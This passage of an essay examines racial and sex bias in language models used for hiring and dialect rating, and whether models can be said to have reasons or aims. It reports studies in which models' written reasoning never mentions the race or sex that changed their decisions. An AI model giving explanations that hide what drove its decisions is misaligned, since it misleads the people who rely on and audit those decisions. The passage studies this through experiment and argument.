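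Hofmann and colleagues had already tested the unfamiliarity explanation with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a bias against dialects in general nor a bias against errors explained their results. The larger models they tested also predicted African American English better than the smaller ones, but their outputs showed more prejudice against its speakers. Unfamiliarity probably contributes to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

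### Explanations that leave out race

One could try to settle the matter by asking the model for its reasons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared models' explanations with their hiring decisions. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or sex, and told the models not to discriminate. This instruction worked until they added ordinary details about an employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same résumés. Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

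Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or sex, first by keyword and then with another language model. They found none, even in the cases they examined most closely, 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. A manager who read only one version of such a résumé and the model's explanation would find an ordinary justification for the decision. Only a comparison of the two versions would show that the candidate's apparent race or sex had changed it.

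The written reasoning still had some influence. In one setup, having the models reason before they answered removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymized résumés adapted to Singapore, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it.

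Models also differ in how openly they discuss race. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search to find factors that changed models' decisions without appearing in their reasoning, and found effects of 3 to 5 percent in hiring. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open and often speculated about applicants' demographics, but it also had racial biases that it didn't mention. Even mentioning race would not prove that it affected the decision, since a model can mention an applicant's race and then give it no weight.

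People also give sincere explanations that leave out what motivated them, as a manager with an unconscious bias does. So a model may have reasons even if its explanation leaves them out, but we have to look for them somewhere other than in what the model writes.

### Finding race and sex inside a model

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where concepts often correspond to directions. To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, on invented scenarios about Black and white people, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them the direction, u. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

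The position of an activation v along this direction is the product ⟨v, u⟩. Let b be the point halfway between the two groups' average positions. The researchers then replaced each activation with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

If the white average is 3 and the Black average is 1, then b is 2 and the edit moves every candidate to position 2. The edit doesn't change anything the model encodes at right angles to u.

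The details about Meta had raised the racial gap in one model, Mistral Small, from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the edit brought the gap close to zero. Across all the open models and prompts, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The models lost little general ability, although one scored 3.7 points lower on a standard test of knowledge. The researchers had derived the race direction from other material, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was whether an alumni group was at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory.

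This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the model and its decisions changed. But the direction captures everything that distinguished the two sets of scenarios, which may include associations with class or schooling as well as race. Intervening inside the model therefore meets the same difficulty of varying race alone. The researchers also couldn't edit the commercial models whose explanations they had searched, so they didn't get both kinds of evidence from any one model.

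### Biases that nothing represents

The edit worked because the model contained something that could be changed. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) describes biases that might not be represented anywhere in a program. Suppose a program predicts whether people are good with computers by finding the five people in its records who are closest to them in age and taking a majority vote. If most older people in the records were bad with computers, the program will classify new older people the same way. Yet it stores only the records and a rule for measuring distance and counting votes, not the generalization that elderly people are bad with computers.

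Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and thinks people can have them too. A man might rush to help his elderly colleague Jan join a video call because she resembles people he has helped before, while believing that age makes no difference.

The program lacks the generalization but represents the trait, because it records everyone's age. Johnson then replaces age with how much a person trusts Fox News, whose viewers tend to be older. This version lacks the trait too, but it still tends to mark down older people. Karvonen and Marks found evidence that the models they tested represent the trait. They did not look for a stored generalization about Black or white candidates, and the models' weights might raise one group's scores without containing anything like a belief about why.

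A model could penalize dialect without representing race at all, if it goes straight from "be feelin" to a low rating. One could test this by editing the race direction found with names while the model rates the two versions of a tweet. If the gap between the ratings closed, the penalty would run through the model's representation of race. I expect much of the penalty to remain, because Black names slightly raise hireability ratings while the dialect lowers them sharply.

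### Would it still use the feature?

A model that uses sex might do so because sex helps it to predict the target or, conceivably, in order to keep women out. Some computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that could distinguish these cases without settling whether a machine has a mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with an agent that has probabilities, a utility function U and several possible actions. Roughly, the agent does a in order to affect an outcome O if some alternative a′ would have been at least as good had O been settled in advance:

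E[U | do(a)] ≤ E[U | do(a′), with O fixed as it would be under a]

Suppose a driver takes the highway to get to work early and burns more fuel as a result. If she were sure to arrive early on either road, she would take the prettier one, so she intends to arrive early. If she were sure to burn the extra fuel on either road, she would still take the highway, so she does not intend to burn it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related definition that researchers can test by observing behavior, including the behavior of language models. *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) draws on criminal law to distinguish direct intent, where the agent wants a result, from oblique intent, where the agent foresees the result as a nearly certain side effect. Oblique intent is not enough to establish discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*.

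The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical employer whose model gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. Suppose 6 of the 20 graduates succeeded, so attending one of the colleges predicts failure even among women. We can treat training as an agent whose utility is accuracy and ask what it would do if one of the feature's two links were removed.

| | The colleges become equally common among men and women, but still predict failure | Only women attend the colleges, but attendance no longer predicts failure |
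|---|---|---|
| Training for accuracy | Keeps marking graduates down | Stops |
| An employer who wants to exclude women | Stops | Keeps marking graduates down |

If 8 of the 20 succeeded, attendance predicts failure only because the graduates are women. Removing its correlation with sex then also removes its correlation with the target, so training and the prejudiced employer would both drop the feature, and we can distinguish them only by using the second column.

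In that case, training also uses the link to sex as a means to accuracy, much as the employer who fires a woman to avoid absences after a pregnancy uses her sex as a means of staying fully staffed. So a model could show no aim to exclude women under this test and still resemble someone who discriminates.

The table describes training, which changes the weights when the data change. A finished scoring formula would keep marking down the graduates in both columns, but only because it can't adjust. A language model can respond to new information in its prompt, so an experimenter could test its decisions directly. The experimenter could add to the prompt that a white novelist wrote the text in imitation of the dialect, or that past employees who wrote in the dialect did just as well as everyone else. If the penalty remained after the model was given the information about past employees, the model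 might have an aim, or it might have failed to use that information.

An agent that wanted to keep Black applicants out would also look for other ways to do it. Most of the evidence here suggests that the models don't, since those in both Törnberg's and Karvonen and Marks's experiments favored applicants with Black names. A human employer might favor them to hide a prejudice, but for a model, training that targeted the most visible bias is a simpler explanation.

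### When a goal is only a description

These tests only work if it makes sense to attribute goals to a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behavior. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win, and on Dennett's view that is all it takes for the computer to want to win.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that on such a view goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They discuss a proposal to measure how well assuming that an agent has a given goal predicts its behavior. A mouse that runs through a maze toward some cheese scores highly. But its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its path fits all three. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good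 a strategy as any other.

Low ratings for dialect are ambiguous in the same way, since they fit a goal of marking down Black people, informal writing or unfamiliar text. But further experiments can distinguish between descriptions that fit the first experiment equally well, as the test with Appalachian English did. The results for names are evidence against any simple attitude toward Black people, because hostility would wrongly predict the ratings for names and favor would wrongly predict the ratings for dialect. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers choose which goals to test, but some goals predict the ratings much better than others.

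On a rival view, associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, a reason must be an internal state that causes the action. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking for such states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a program that examined the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against Karvonen and Marks's method, which examines activations instead of raw weights, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task.

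Their better argument uses the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. The mouse internally tracks a color, though we would naturally say it is looking for cheese. A model could likewise track grammatical features that pick out Black speakers without tracking race itself.

Others deny that machines can act for reasons at all, because machines lack moral understanding. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons, that machines can neither make moral judgments nor act for the right reasons. That may be a good argument against blaming a model, but it is less convincing as an argument that a model cannot discriminate, because discriminating requires a reason of some kind but not a moral one. An employer with no grasp of morality could still turn people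 away for being Black.

### What a representation of race would establish

A model whose activations reveal an applicant's race may not be using race to make its decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models' internal representations differed more between demographic groups than their behavior did. A better test is to edit the representation and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the model was using race or something closely associated with it, which is enough to meet a causal definition of discrimination.

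A state in a language model that responds to names and colleges alike, and that changes the decision, may also be enough for some reason-based definitions. The name-swap experiments left open whether anything in a model plays the part of an employer's belief about an applicant's race, and such a state comes close. On Davidson's view, it would still have to combine with something like a desire to count as a reason. But courts that hold employers responsible for unconscious bias do not require a conscious desire, and it would be hard to explain why an employer's unconscious impression of race counts while a similar state in a model does not.

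An aim to disadvantage someone requires more than a representation of race that affects decisions. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the representation of race raised Black candidates' chances and lowered white candidates', but nothing suggested that the models were trying to harm white people. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that models favored Black and female candidates, while penalizing disabled ones, and traced the pattern to the training data and to how later training reshaped the models' internal representations. A model would show evidence of an aim if it kept lowering one group's chances after this had stopped helping with its task, and switched to other features when the first ones no longer identified the group.
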